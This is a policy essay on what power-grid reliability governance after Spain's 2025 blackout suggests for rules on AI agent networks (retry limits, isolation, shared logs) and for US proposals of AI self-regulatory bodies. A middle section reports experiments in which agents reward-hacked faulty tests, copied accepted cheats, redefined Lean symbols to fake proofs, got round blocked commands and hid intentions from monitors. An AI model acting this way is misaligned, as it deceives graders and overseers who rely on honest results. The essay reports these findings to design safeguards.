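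In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported that in early December the CNMC was preparing its first proposed fines, for minor violations with a maximum of €600,000 each. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that only three cases are in the "very serious" category, involving Iberdrola, the nuclear operator ANAT and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. Spanish law allows fines of up to €60 million in that category.

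This is not slow by US standards, since the settlements over the 2011 blackout took three to four years. The CNMC also cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because the company had relied so heavily on gas-fired plants to stabilize the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). Such an incentive could backfire, because it makes an operator pay for being cautious.

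### New rules since the blackout

Spain changed its own rules first, revising Operational Procedure 7.4 on June 12, 2025, just over six weeks after the blackout, so that renewable plants could help control the voltage. Work on such a large change had probably begun before the blackout, but the revision addressed one of the main causes nine months before the panel's final report.

The panel made more than 20 recommendations for TSOs, plant owners and regulators. Several would need changes to binding rules:

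- Generators should respond to the voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor.
- Spain should keep its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts.
- Small solar installations should ride through periods of high voltage.
- Defense plans should respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as to low frequency.
- Load-shedding relays should avoid disconnecting circuits that are supplying power to the grid.
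- Plants that restart the grid should undergo realistic tests every three years.

The panel called these recommendations voluntary and had no mandate to check whether anyone followed them. It also found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe, and it amended two recommendations from that earlier inquiry. Europe thus has the problem NERC had with its guidelines for solar plants, which were good advice but did not prevent a repeat.

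Making the advice binding across Europe requires revising the codes. ACER sent the Commission a revised code for generators in December 2023, but the Commission had not adopted it when the blackout happened 16 months later. The 2019 regulation required the Commission to review all existing codes by July 1, 2025, and to consider moving some of their provisions into ordinary EU legislation. Moving them would give them more political weight but make them harder to update.

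### The two models compared

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Industry volunteers under NERC | ENTSO-E or the EU DSO entity, with a drafting committee |
| Who can change the text | NERC, which FERC can order to act | ACER before adoption, and the Commission |
| Who investigates a major blackout | Usually FERC and NERC | A panel of TSOs, coordination centers and regulators |
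| Who punishes companies | Regional entities, NERC and FERC | National regulators |
| Speed of a recent rule | 21 months from FERC's order to its approval of the ride-through standard | 32 months from ACER's guideline to adoption of the cybersecurity code |

Europe's main advantage is that a minority of companies cannot block a rule. But this advantage would have made little difference in Spain, where the worst gaps were in national procedures and in compliance with them. The Commission's power to rewrite a code is useful only after someone recognizes that the code is inadequate. Before 2025, European rules were written as if a shortage of power were the main danger.

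The US model is stronger on enforcement across borders. FERC and NERC can pursue a company in Arizona for a blackout in California. Portugal kept its own grid to the stricter limit of 420 kilovolts, and none of its plants disconnected until 12:33:18, when the cascade in Spain was almost over. It still lost all its power, and its regulator cannot fine a Spanish plant.

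## What containment and interoperability rules for agents could say

If failures spread from one AI agent to another, a company that supervises its own agents carefully could still be as exposed to other companies' agents as Portugal was to Spain's grid. Recent experiments show that at least one kind of failure does spread this way.

### How cheating spread among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions forbade code written to fit particular test inputs and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent therefore had to fail the faulty test or report it, but an agent could cheat by writing code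 that returned the wrong answer the test required.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labeled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. After a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

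Correcting the record afterward helped less than one might expect:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

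The rows come from separate experiments with one model, so small differences mean little. But the large gap between the last two rows suggests that a warning has to arrive before the grading system accepts the cheat.

Vaid also linked agents into networks of 256, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

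These experiments are good evidence that cheating can spread but weak evidence of how often it does in ordinary business. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Four fifths of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind experiment, though no one had planted a cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, and other agents found the fraudulent techniques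 when they searched it for good ones. The swarm soon had fraudulent solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* covers a security incident in which a swarm of agents shared a message board. One OpenAI agent's reasoning shows that it used exploits other agents had suggested. The foundation thinks the behavior spread through the swarm but is unsure how strongly, because an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The foundation has no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

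None of these cases involved an overloaded service. The argument for rules about overload rests on arithmetic and on what happened to the grid.

### What MCP and A2A leave open

Any rules would have to build on the protocols agents already use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools, such as a database or a payment service. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents send one another messages and tasks.

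| Subject | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Clients should state a name and version with each request | Each agent publishes a card with its name and skills; a signature is optional |
| Permissions | Optional; a token works with one server only | The card may list security schemes |
| Messages | Set formats for requests, results and errors | Set formats for messages and tasks; agents keep their plans and tools private |
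| Overload | Servers must limit the rate of calls, but each chooses its own limit | No main operation deals with it |
| Stopping | A client can cancel one request | A client can cancel one task |
| Isolating a group of agents | No operation for it | No operation for it |

A client can put any name in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) request. It proves who it acts for through authorization, which MCP's *Authorization* (2026) leaves optional. If a company uses authorization, its servers must reject tokens issued for other servers, and clients should request only the permissions they need.

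A2A has a similar gap. The page *A2A agent cards* from specification.website lists signatures and security schemes as optional fields, and Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* warns that unsigned cards let an impostor pose as another agent. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also includes the principle of "opaque execution", which lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal reasoning. This protects trade secrets, but a company can judge another company's agent only by what that agent sends.

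Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to limit the rate of calls but does not specify which calls to refuse first when a server is overloaded. Remote MCP servers use HTTP, the web's basic protocol, which has codes for "too many requests" and "service unavailable" and a way to tell the caller how long to wait, but no common rule requires agents to obey these signals. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing rate limits and isolation failures among its threat categories.

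Under the Model Context Protocol, a client stops work in progress by canceling a single request, and the server may ignore the message if it cannot cancel that request. A company can also cut off an agent by revoking its access tokens. But an agent that uses ten protected servers needs ten tokens, possibly from different issuers, so revoking them all could take a while.

Model Context Protocol (2025) acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. The US National Security Agency took much the same view in May 2026. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) called for careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools. A protocol is like a plug-and-socket standard, which lets equipment connect but does not set the protective relays.

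### Six rules from the grid

Six grid practices have plausible counterparts for agents:

| Grid practice | Rule for agents | Whose proposal |
|---|---|---|
| N-1 planning | Essential tasks must continue after the loss of any one model or service | The author's |
| Load shedding | An overloaded service refuses low-priority requests first | The author's |
| Limits on how fast load returns | Callers may retry only a few times, and must wait between attempts | The author's |
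| Islanding | Companies agree in advance which groups of agents to separate, and how | The author's, building on the circuit breakers of Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* |
| Ride-through | A brief interruption must not make agents abandon tasks or all switch services | The author's |
| Disturbance recording | Companies log requests under a shared trace number | The author's, extending an MCP convention |

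### Planning for the loss of a model

Suppose two companies each host a model that can answer 7,000 requests a second, and each receives 5,000. If one goes down and all its users switch, the other receives 10,000. A strict N-1 limit would hold each company to 3,500, leaving half of the total capacity idle. A looser limit would let both run at 5,000 if they had agreed in advance which 3,000 requests a second to refuse. NERC's planning standard similarly lets some customers lose power but forbids a cascade.

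A second host does not protect against a fault in the model itself. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates understates the chance that they all fail. If three agents check an invoice and each misses an error 5% of the time, all three would miss it only 0.0125% of the time if their misses were independent. If all three run on one model and always miss the same errors, the figure is 5%, 400 times as high.

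A planner therefore has to consider the loss of any element that can fail all at once, such as a model version, a hosting service or an identity check. If a thousand agents in a network run on one model, the planner has to prepare for losing all of them together.

Xing and Lin point out that backup systems use a lot of computing power and energy, and suggest reducing redundancy when risk is low. That makes sense for extra checks on routine work, but cutting spare capacity this way would be dangerous, because operators thought their systems were secure when the blackouts of 2003 and 2011 began.

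### Refusals and retries

A generator that disconnects stops affecting the frequency once the grid has adjusted, but agents often resend failed requests. Pan and colleagues list unlimited retries among the ways an agent can fail even when each of its outputs looks reasonable.

Suppose that a service receives 8,000 new requests a second, its capacity falls to 7,000, and callers repeat each failed attempt up to three times. If *f* is the chance that an attempt fails, then 8,000*f* requests a second need a second attempt, 8,000*f*² need a third and 8,000*f*³ need a fourth. The total number of attempts per second, *A*, is:

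$$A = 8000\,(1 + f + f^2 + f^3)$$

The service completes 7,000 attempts a second, so *A*(1 − *f*) = 7,000. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by (1 − *f*) gives:

$$8000\,(1 - f^4) = 7000 \qquad\text{so}\qquad f^4 = \tfrac{1}{8},\quad f \approx 0.595$$

*A* is then 7,000/(1 − *f*), or about 17,300 attempts a second. The retries more than double the traffic but don't reduce the total number of requests that fail. One request in eight still fails all four attempts, which is 1,000 a second, the same as the shortage of capacity.

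If a gateway in front of the service refuses 1,000 low-priority requests a second, and their callers do not retry, the service receives 7,000 attempts and completes them all. The same number of requests fail, but somebody has now chosen which ones.

The calculation assumes that:

- new requests keep arriving at 8,000 a second, and the retries have had time to settle into a steady rate;
- every attempt has the same chance of success, including repeated ones;
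- failed attempts take up none of the service's capacity;
- the gateway can recognize low-priority requests, and their callers accept a refusal.

The assumption that failed attempts take no work is optimistic. If each one takes a tenth as much work as a completed attempt, attempts climb to about 22,300 a second and only about 5,300 succeed. Retries would also hinder recovery. If capacity returned to 8,000 requests a second, enough for every new request, the service would still complete only about 6,950. Unless callers stopped retrying, it would need a capacity of about 8,315 to clear the overload.

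Retries can also multiply between layers of software. A client program may retry automatically. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should also pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. If the model calls a tool four times and the program makes up to four attempts per call, a single step can produce 16 attempts. A retry limit should therefore apply to the whole task and be passed along with each request. Callers should also wait a random time before retrying, so that they do not all retry at once.

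The gateway must be able to identify urgent requests. The July revision of MCP began requiring headers that name the method and the tool, so a gateway can sort and count requests without reading their contents. These headers do not show urgency, since the same payment tool might handle a hospital's oxygen order and a concert ticket purchase. But MCP also lets a server specify tool parameters to be copied into headers, so a priority label could be sent that way without changing the protocol.

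Repeating an action can do harm even when there is plenty of capacity. If a connection breaks, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to resend the request with a new ID. A payment service that had already paid could then pay again. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes the NSA's warning that idempotency, the property that a repeated request has the same effect as a single one, "is not directly enforced by MCP". A rule for consequential actions should require a separate task number that stays the same across retries, so that the server can recognize a payment it has already made.

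### Separating groups of agents

In software, a circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service for a set time. Pan and colleagues recommend circuit breakers for networks of agents, along with independent verification and choosing carefully which agents to connect. Another idea, from the power grid, is to decide beforehand where the network may split and whether each piece can run on its own.

A retailer might put its purchasing agents in one group and its payment agents in another. If the purchasing agents start placing bad orders, the company cuts the link between the groups. Purchasing agents can still collect quotes, and payment agents can still pay invoices that people have approved, but no new order leads to a payment. Each group needs a list of what it can do alone and the name of a person who can reconnect it. Suppliers also need to know the plan, or their agents may keep retrying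 when they get no reply.

Vaid's results suggest separating agents from shared records as well as from one another. In the experiment with an AI reviewer, cheats the reviewer rejected stayed in the record, and a third of the agents still cheated. Vaid proposes accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and says researchers still need to test whether deleting rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading. Until then, deleting them is a sensible precaution, as long as investigators keep a copy.

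Restarting agents may also help. When the same agent moved to a new problem, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the accepted cheat's influence seems to have stayed in the old conversation, so a company that reconnects a group after an incident should start new conversations and check any notes it carries over.

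Xing and Lin propose interrupt signals that override an agent's decisions and return a system to an earlier safe state. This works for a file or a database, but an agent cannot take back an email that someone has read. Agents that act on the outside world therefore have to be isolated early.

### Riding through an interruption

Thousands of agents could all switch to the same backup model after three failed calls and overload it. Data centers in Virginia made a similar simultaneous switch to backup power in 2024. A ride-through rule would require agents to wait through a short interruption and then switch in stages, up to the load that the backup's operator has agreed to accept.

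MCP makes waiting harder because a remote server must treat a dropped connection as a cancellation. A half-second network fault can therefore end a long task, and every affected client has to start again. An optional MCP extension for long tasks avoids this by letting the client disconnect and check progress later. A ride-through rule could require this extension for any task that takes more than, say, a minute.

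A generator has to keep producing power during a disturbance, but an agent should sometimes pause. If a payment agent loses contact with its fraud check, the rule would require it to save its progress and delay the payment until contact is restored. NERC similarly lets a solar plant pause at very low voltage if the plant recovers quickly afterward.

### Common logs

After the 2025 blackout, investigators could not explain some disconnections because plant owners had no records. Agents produce records easily, but one task may leave records at five companies, and nobody may be able to match them. MCP now has a convention for passing a trace number with each request. However, MCP only recommends that clients log their use of tools, so investigators may trace a request to a company that kept no record of it.

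A logging rule could require every company that handles a consequential request to record the trace number, the time, the permission used, the model version and the result, including refusals and retries. It would not need to cover the agents' private reasoning. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft design for software that sits between agents and tools, combines an audit record with rate limits and checks on tool calls. A gateway is a good place to keep the log because the agent cannot edit it there.

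Pan and colleagues argue that reports of AI failures rarely include how much work the system did, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Ten wrong payments would be alarming in a thousand but might be fewer than human clerks would make in ten million. Companies should therefore report total tool calls or hours of work along with their failures. The model version also matters because, as Pan and colleagues argue, old test results may no longer apply after a company changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

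These rules can go out of date quickly. A log standard from early 2026 might well have relied on MCP's session number, which the July revision removed. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) warns that early standards can lock in flawed designs, especially in robots and medical devices that stay in use for years while models change within weeks. It also warns that incompatible products from different vendors would be disastrous. The best compromise is to specify what companies must be able to do, such as trace a payment across five firms, and leave the message format to the protocols.

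### Where agents differ from generators

Four differences between agents and power equipment weaken these rules to varying degrees:

| Rule | No shared signal | Errors that look valid | Agents that adapt | Isolation that blocks repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-loss planning | Survives | Survives for outages, but not for undetected errors | Survives if companies repeat the tests | Survives |
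| Priority refusals | Survive at a single service | Survive | Need priorities that agents cannot set | Need exemptions for repair |
| Retry limits | Survive | Survive | Need a count outside the agent | Survive |
| Isolation | Needs an agreed trigger | Needs checks on content | Needs enforcement outside the agent | Needs an open repair channel |
| Ride-through | Survives | Survives for interruptions only | Needs limits on switching | Survives |
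| Common logs | Survive | Survive, but help only afterward | Need storage that agents cannot edit | Need to stay reachable |

Agent networks have no shared signal like the grid's frequency. A service can measure its own queue, which is enough for refusing requests and limiting retries, but the queue doesn't show whether a distant service is failing. Companies could publish their load, but the figures may arrive late, and a company might hesitate to disclose its problems. Staged load shedding across many firms is therefore the part of the grid model that transfers worst. Isolation can work with cruder triggers, such as a set number of failed payments within a minute.

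Errors that look like valid messages are a harder problem. A relay can measure the difference between a short circuit and a heavy load, but a wrong price has the same format as a right one. MCP clients can check that a weather tool returned a number for the temperature, but that number may be for the wrong city. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case that Pan and colleagues mention, an airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a circuit breaker would not have detected anything unusual in the conversation.

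Rules about volume still work because they do not depend on content. Isolation requires finding the error first. Xing and Lin suggest checkpoints where a planning agent accepts a model's output only after it passes certain tests, and a person reviews doubtful cases. Vaid's AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, which shows that checking can work well when the task has clear rules. Checking whether a supplier's quote is reasonable would be much less reliable.

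Unlike a generator, an agent may itself look for ways around a standard, as a generator's owner might. The grading software in the DeepMind experiment blocked four Lean commands, and an agent found another that served the same purpose. Vaid describes earlier research in which models trained against a monitor kept cheating and learned to hide their intentions from it. An agent that gets faster service by calling its request urgent may start calling every request urgent. Pan and colleagues propose putting limits into permissions and gates "that the agent cannot waive", and treating an agent's authority like that of an untrusted account.

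That solution depends on the server reliably identifying who is making each request. If it counts retries by the client's stated name, the count can restart as soon as the agent changes its name. Any rule that limits what an agent may do should therefore require authorization, which MCP leaves optional, for consequential requests. The server can then count requests by credential, and the company that owns the credential can assign a fixed share of high-priority requests.

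Isolation can also cut off the service that would fix the fault. When utilities in Texas shed load, they cut power to gas facilities that supplied power plants. A company that isolates its agents might block the update that corrects them, or the login service its engineers need to reach them. Isolation would also block warnings from honest agents. Such warnings did more to slow the spread in Vaid's networks than anything else there.

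An isolation plan needs a narrow channel that stays open for updates, logs, warnings and commands from authorized people. The channel should accept only signed messages in a few fixed formats, since attackers would try to use it too. Warnings need particular care because a false one could stop healthy agents. Companies should regularly test the channel while the agents are cut off from everything else, because emergency plans can fail when they are needed. When Spain restarted its grid in 2025, some of the plants in the restart plan were unavailable.

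## Who could set and enforce rules for agent networks

Rules on retries, logs and isolation work only if many companies follow them, but nobody in the United States can yet make them binding across a network of agents. Most existing proposals cover a much smaller group, the developers of the most powerful AI models.

### A NERC for AI developers

In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, the policy adviser Christopher Covino proposed that Congress copy the grid's arrangement. An industry body would write and enforce standards for AI developers, and a technically competent federal agency would oversee it. He wrote during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would originally have created a state division to regulate developers. The industry opposed the bill, legislators weakened it, and the governor later vetoed it. Covino thought Congress would never pass anything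 similar, but that developers might eventually accept self-regulation as "the lesser of two evils".

He also criticized a Senate plan that encouraged rules for the banks and hospitals that use AI but none for developers, comparing this to regulating drivers but not carmakers. In an agent network, rules for developers alone would miss the companies that run the agents. A developer can make a model less likely to cheat, but the retailer that runs a purchasing agent decides how often it retries and how much it may spend. NERC's standards cover both the owners of equipment and the companies that operate it.

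Covino admitted that nobody was ready for such a body, since the grid's self-regulation had taken decades to develop. He suggested building on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

### An industry body under federal supervision

By the summer of 2026 the idea had influential supporters, but they modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

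*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a version for AI in April. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar "Frontier AI Standards Body" and wanted independent experts to review models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing its own plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). Claims Journal (2026) reported that it was unclear what tests the White House plan would require or who would pay for them. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

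*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) contains the most detailed plan. Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the proposed body, a threshold only a handful of models now reach. The body's own engineers would draft the rules, and a board with a small majority of independent members would approve them. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while a federal supervisor would reserve its resources for large fines and model suspensions.

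Thomas gives this supervisor more power than FERC has. The supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas argues that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response, but this understates FERC's influence, since its pressure led NERC to adopt Rule 321.

### Verifiers licensed by the government

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, takes a different approach. A new official in the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

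| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish reports on new models; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit |
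| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Defying the order could cost $10 million a day. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on the same subjects, which California, New York and Illinois have already regulated.

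LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes how little the bill provides for the office that would run the system. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that an earlier discussion draft also relied on verifiers, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.

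Several states have begun with voluntary versions. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the verifier model, announced in April that Virginia had ordered a study. Fathom also reports that Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company defend itself in civil lawsuits. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 813, on August 30 and sent it to the governor, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

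A utility cannot choose which regional entity audits it, but under the FRONTIER Act a developer could choose its verifier. A strict verifier might therefore lose customers to a lenient one. The bill's sponsors recognize the danger, since they would have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are. But those reports would describe the problem only after it had occurred.

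### A promise to self-police

The federal government has so far settled for a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

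The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that this will lead to an industry self-regulatory body. A new White House task force would advise that body. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, and he oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC. The task force first met on October 16 and has a term of 120 days, according to 杨's *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

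Competition weakened a similar voluntary arrangement in the electricity industry before 2005, and AI developers already compete fiercely. Thomas gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety commitment because it saw little sense in acting alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

### Filling the ERO's roles

None of these proposals covers every role that NERC, FERC and the grid's operators perform:

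| Role | Closest candidate for agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The FRONTIER Act's list of large developers | Companies that only run agents |
| Drafting body | The Frontier Model Forum, the hosts of agent protocols, or NIST | Power to bind companies |
| Overseer | CAISI | Power to order or approve rules |
| Real-time coordinator | None | A view across companies, and authority over them |
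| Incident analyst | The Commerce Department, under the FRONTIER Act | Reports of smaller failures |
| Enforcer | The Justice Department and states, with evidence from verifiers | Duties for companies that run agents |

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds depend on training and spending, so a bank that ran a million agents on another company's model would not have to register. A registry for agent networks would work better if it listed companies by function, as NERC's does. Separate categories could cover companies that host models, check identities or run agents that make payments.

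Size thresholds would also have to account for shared models. Suppose 10,000 shops each make 500 payments a day through agents on the same model. Each shop would be far below a threshold of 100,000 payments a day, but one faulty update to the model could affect all 5 million of their daily payments. Registering the company that hosts the model would cover this risk with one registration, and the shops' payment services could enforce limits on retries.

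The Frontier Model Forum has the most relevant membership for drafting rules about models. In April, Thomas wrote that every major developer except xAI belonged, and called the forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organization. But it represents developers, and rules for agent networks would also impose costs on the banks, retailers and software firms that run agents. Those companies and their customers would need votes too.

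The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts both A2A and the Model Context Protocol. The engineers who maintain these protocols are the right people to decide how a message should carry a trace number, but they cannot make a company keep its logs. Morabito and Tatipamula warn that corporate platforms, rather than open requirements, have driven many agent protocols. They point out that QUIC, an internet protocol that began at Google, needed years of standardization and significant redesign before it became a basic part of the internet.

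The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less tied to any one company, but it has no regulatory power. Its work on agent standards could still provide text for later binding rules, as NERC's voluntary criteria did for the grid.

CAISI, which is part of NIST, has the technical expertise to oversee a drafting body. Thomas would turn its testing and coordination staff into a new regulator within the Commerce Department. He considers the SEC experienced at supervising private regulators but unable to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. A completely new agency would avoid old habits but could take years to set up.

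The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would instead create several private bodies, each supervised by the agency that already handles the risk. For example, a cybersecurity body might answer to CISA, with CAISI setting minimum requirements for all the bodies. This makes sense for testing whether a model can help make a weapon, but it fits agent networks less well because a single purchase can involve a retailer, a credit-scoring service and a bank, each with a different regulator. The 2003 blackout exposed a similar gap between the grid operators MISO and PJM.

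Nobody has proposed a counterpart to the reliability coordinator for agent networks. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be too slow. A verifier would have 72 hours just to refer a danger, while the cascade that blacked out San Diego took eleven minutes. Model hosts and payment networks can block traffic within seconds, but each sees mainly its own service and loses money by blocking its customers.

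A coordinator for one function, such as payments by agents, would be the easiest place to start. Banks and payment services would give it live data and agree in advance which groups of agents it could isolate. A binding rule would have to require these companies to obey the coordinator, as one does on the grid.

Incident reporting under the FRONTIER Act has a different weakness, which is that it would normally miss smaller failures. The Act would cover stolen model weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. An overload that delayed payments for an hour would not normally qualify. NERC's event analysis program includes failures much smaller than those the Act lists.

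The bill would also let state attorneys general receive developers' reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. As with the power grid, the threat of penalties could make companies less candid, so a separate analyst should keep their reports from enforcement staff.

Banks and model hosts could refuse to deal with agents from an unregistered company. This would give an enforcer for agents a tool that the grid's enforcer lacks, because disconnecting a utility would black out its customers. Such a refusal could be a severe punishment for a business that depends on its agents, so it matters a great deal who decides when to use it.

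### Companies that can move

NERC supervises fewer than 2,000 companies, and they cannot move their power lines abroad. An agent operator can rent computers in another country or switch to a model anyone can download. There could also be far more agent operators than utilities. That need not rule out supervision, since FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, but FINRA's $1.3 billion budget is roughly ten times NERC's.

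Thomas faces a similar problem with foreign AI models. He would bar US cloud companies and other businesses from offering a foreign model unless the industry body had certified it. Determined individuals would get around this, but he expects such rules to reach business use, which accounts for most of the volume. Regulators of agents could likewise place duties on US banks, cloud companies and large marketplaces. A foreign operator that wanted to pay an American supplier would still have to meet the bank's conditions.

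Cost is a harder problem. Regulated utilities can often charge their customers for reliability, but most companies that run agents have no guarantee of recovering what they spend on it. Thomas would fund the AI body through a charge on computing providers, who would pass it on to their customers. The charge would not pay for the second model that a retailer might have to keep ready, so the retailer would have to raise its prices or accept a lower profit. Raising prices would be easier if the rule also bound its competitors, which is one reason a company might prefer mandatory standards to voluntary ones.

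### Competitors that agree on rules

Competitors who meet to agree on safety rules can be accused of running a cartel. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The allegation is unproven, but the suit may make company lawyers cautious about any joint standard.

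Trump's encouragement to meet does not change antitrust law. Thomas argues that FINRA's members can coordinate without antitrust liability because Congress wrote that structure into law, and that a statute could do the same for AI. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt from antitrust liability.

Any exemption should depend on what the rule covers. A shared limit on retries has a clear safety purpose and little effect on prices. A rule that every agent must buy its identity certificate from one member company could shut out competitors, even if the certificate improved security. Congress anticipated this kind of problem on the grid by forbidding FERC to defer to NERC on competition.

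### The limits on private regulators

US courts generally allow private bodies to help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. In 2020, for example, Congress created a private authority to write and enforce horse racing rules under the Federal Trade Commission. Two years later a federal appeals court held the law unconstitutional because the commission had to approve any rule consistent with the law and could not modify the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission the power to modify them the following month, and another appeals court upheld the amended law.

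Appeals courts then disagreed about whether the authority could enforce its rules. In 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of its ruling that a private organization could help run a telecommunications subsidy program because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions.

The timing of government review can matter as much as who has the final say. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, another appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Cato Institute explains that expulsion can effectively put a broker out of business, so a later review might come too late.

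NERC is in a fairly strong position under these rulings because FERC must approve every standard, and companies can ask FERC to review a penalty before it takes effect. FERC cannot edit a standard itself, which could be a weakness because some courts have suggested that a supervisor needs this power. But FERC decides whether each standard is in the public interest and can order changes, so it has more control over policy than the trade commission had under the original racing law. FERC also protected NERC from constitutional challenges when it rejected NERC's requests for lighter oversight.

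Federal review may not satisfy every critic. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its officials hold real executive power without being appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The same argument seems to apply to NERC, since its members' representatives elect most of its trustees. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in a pending court case, so it is an advocate's position and not settled law.

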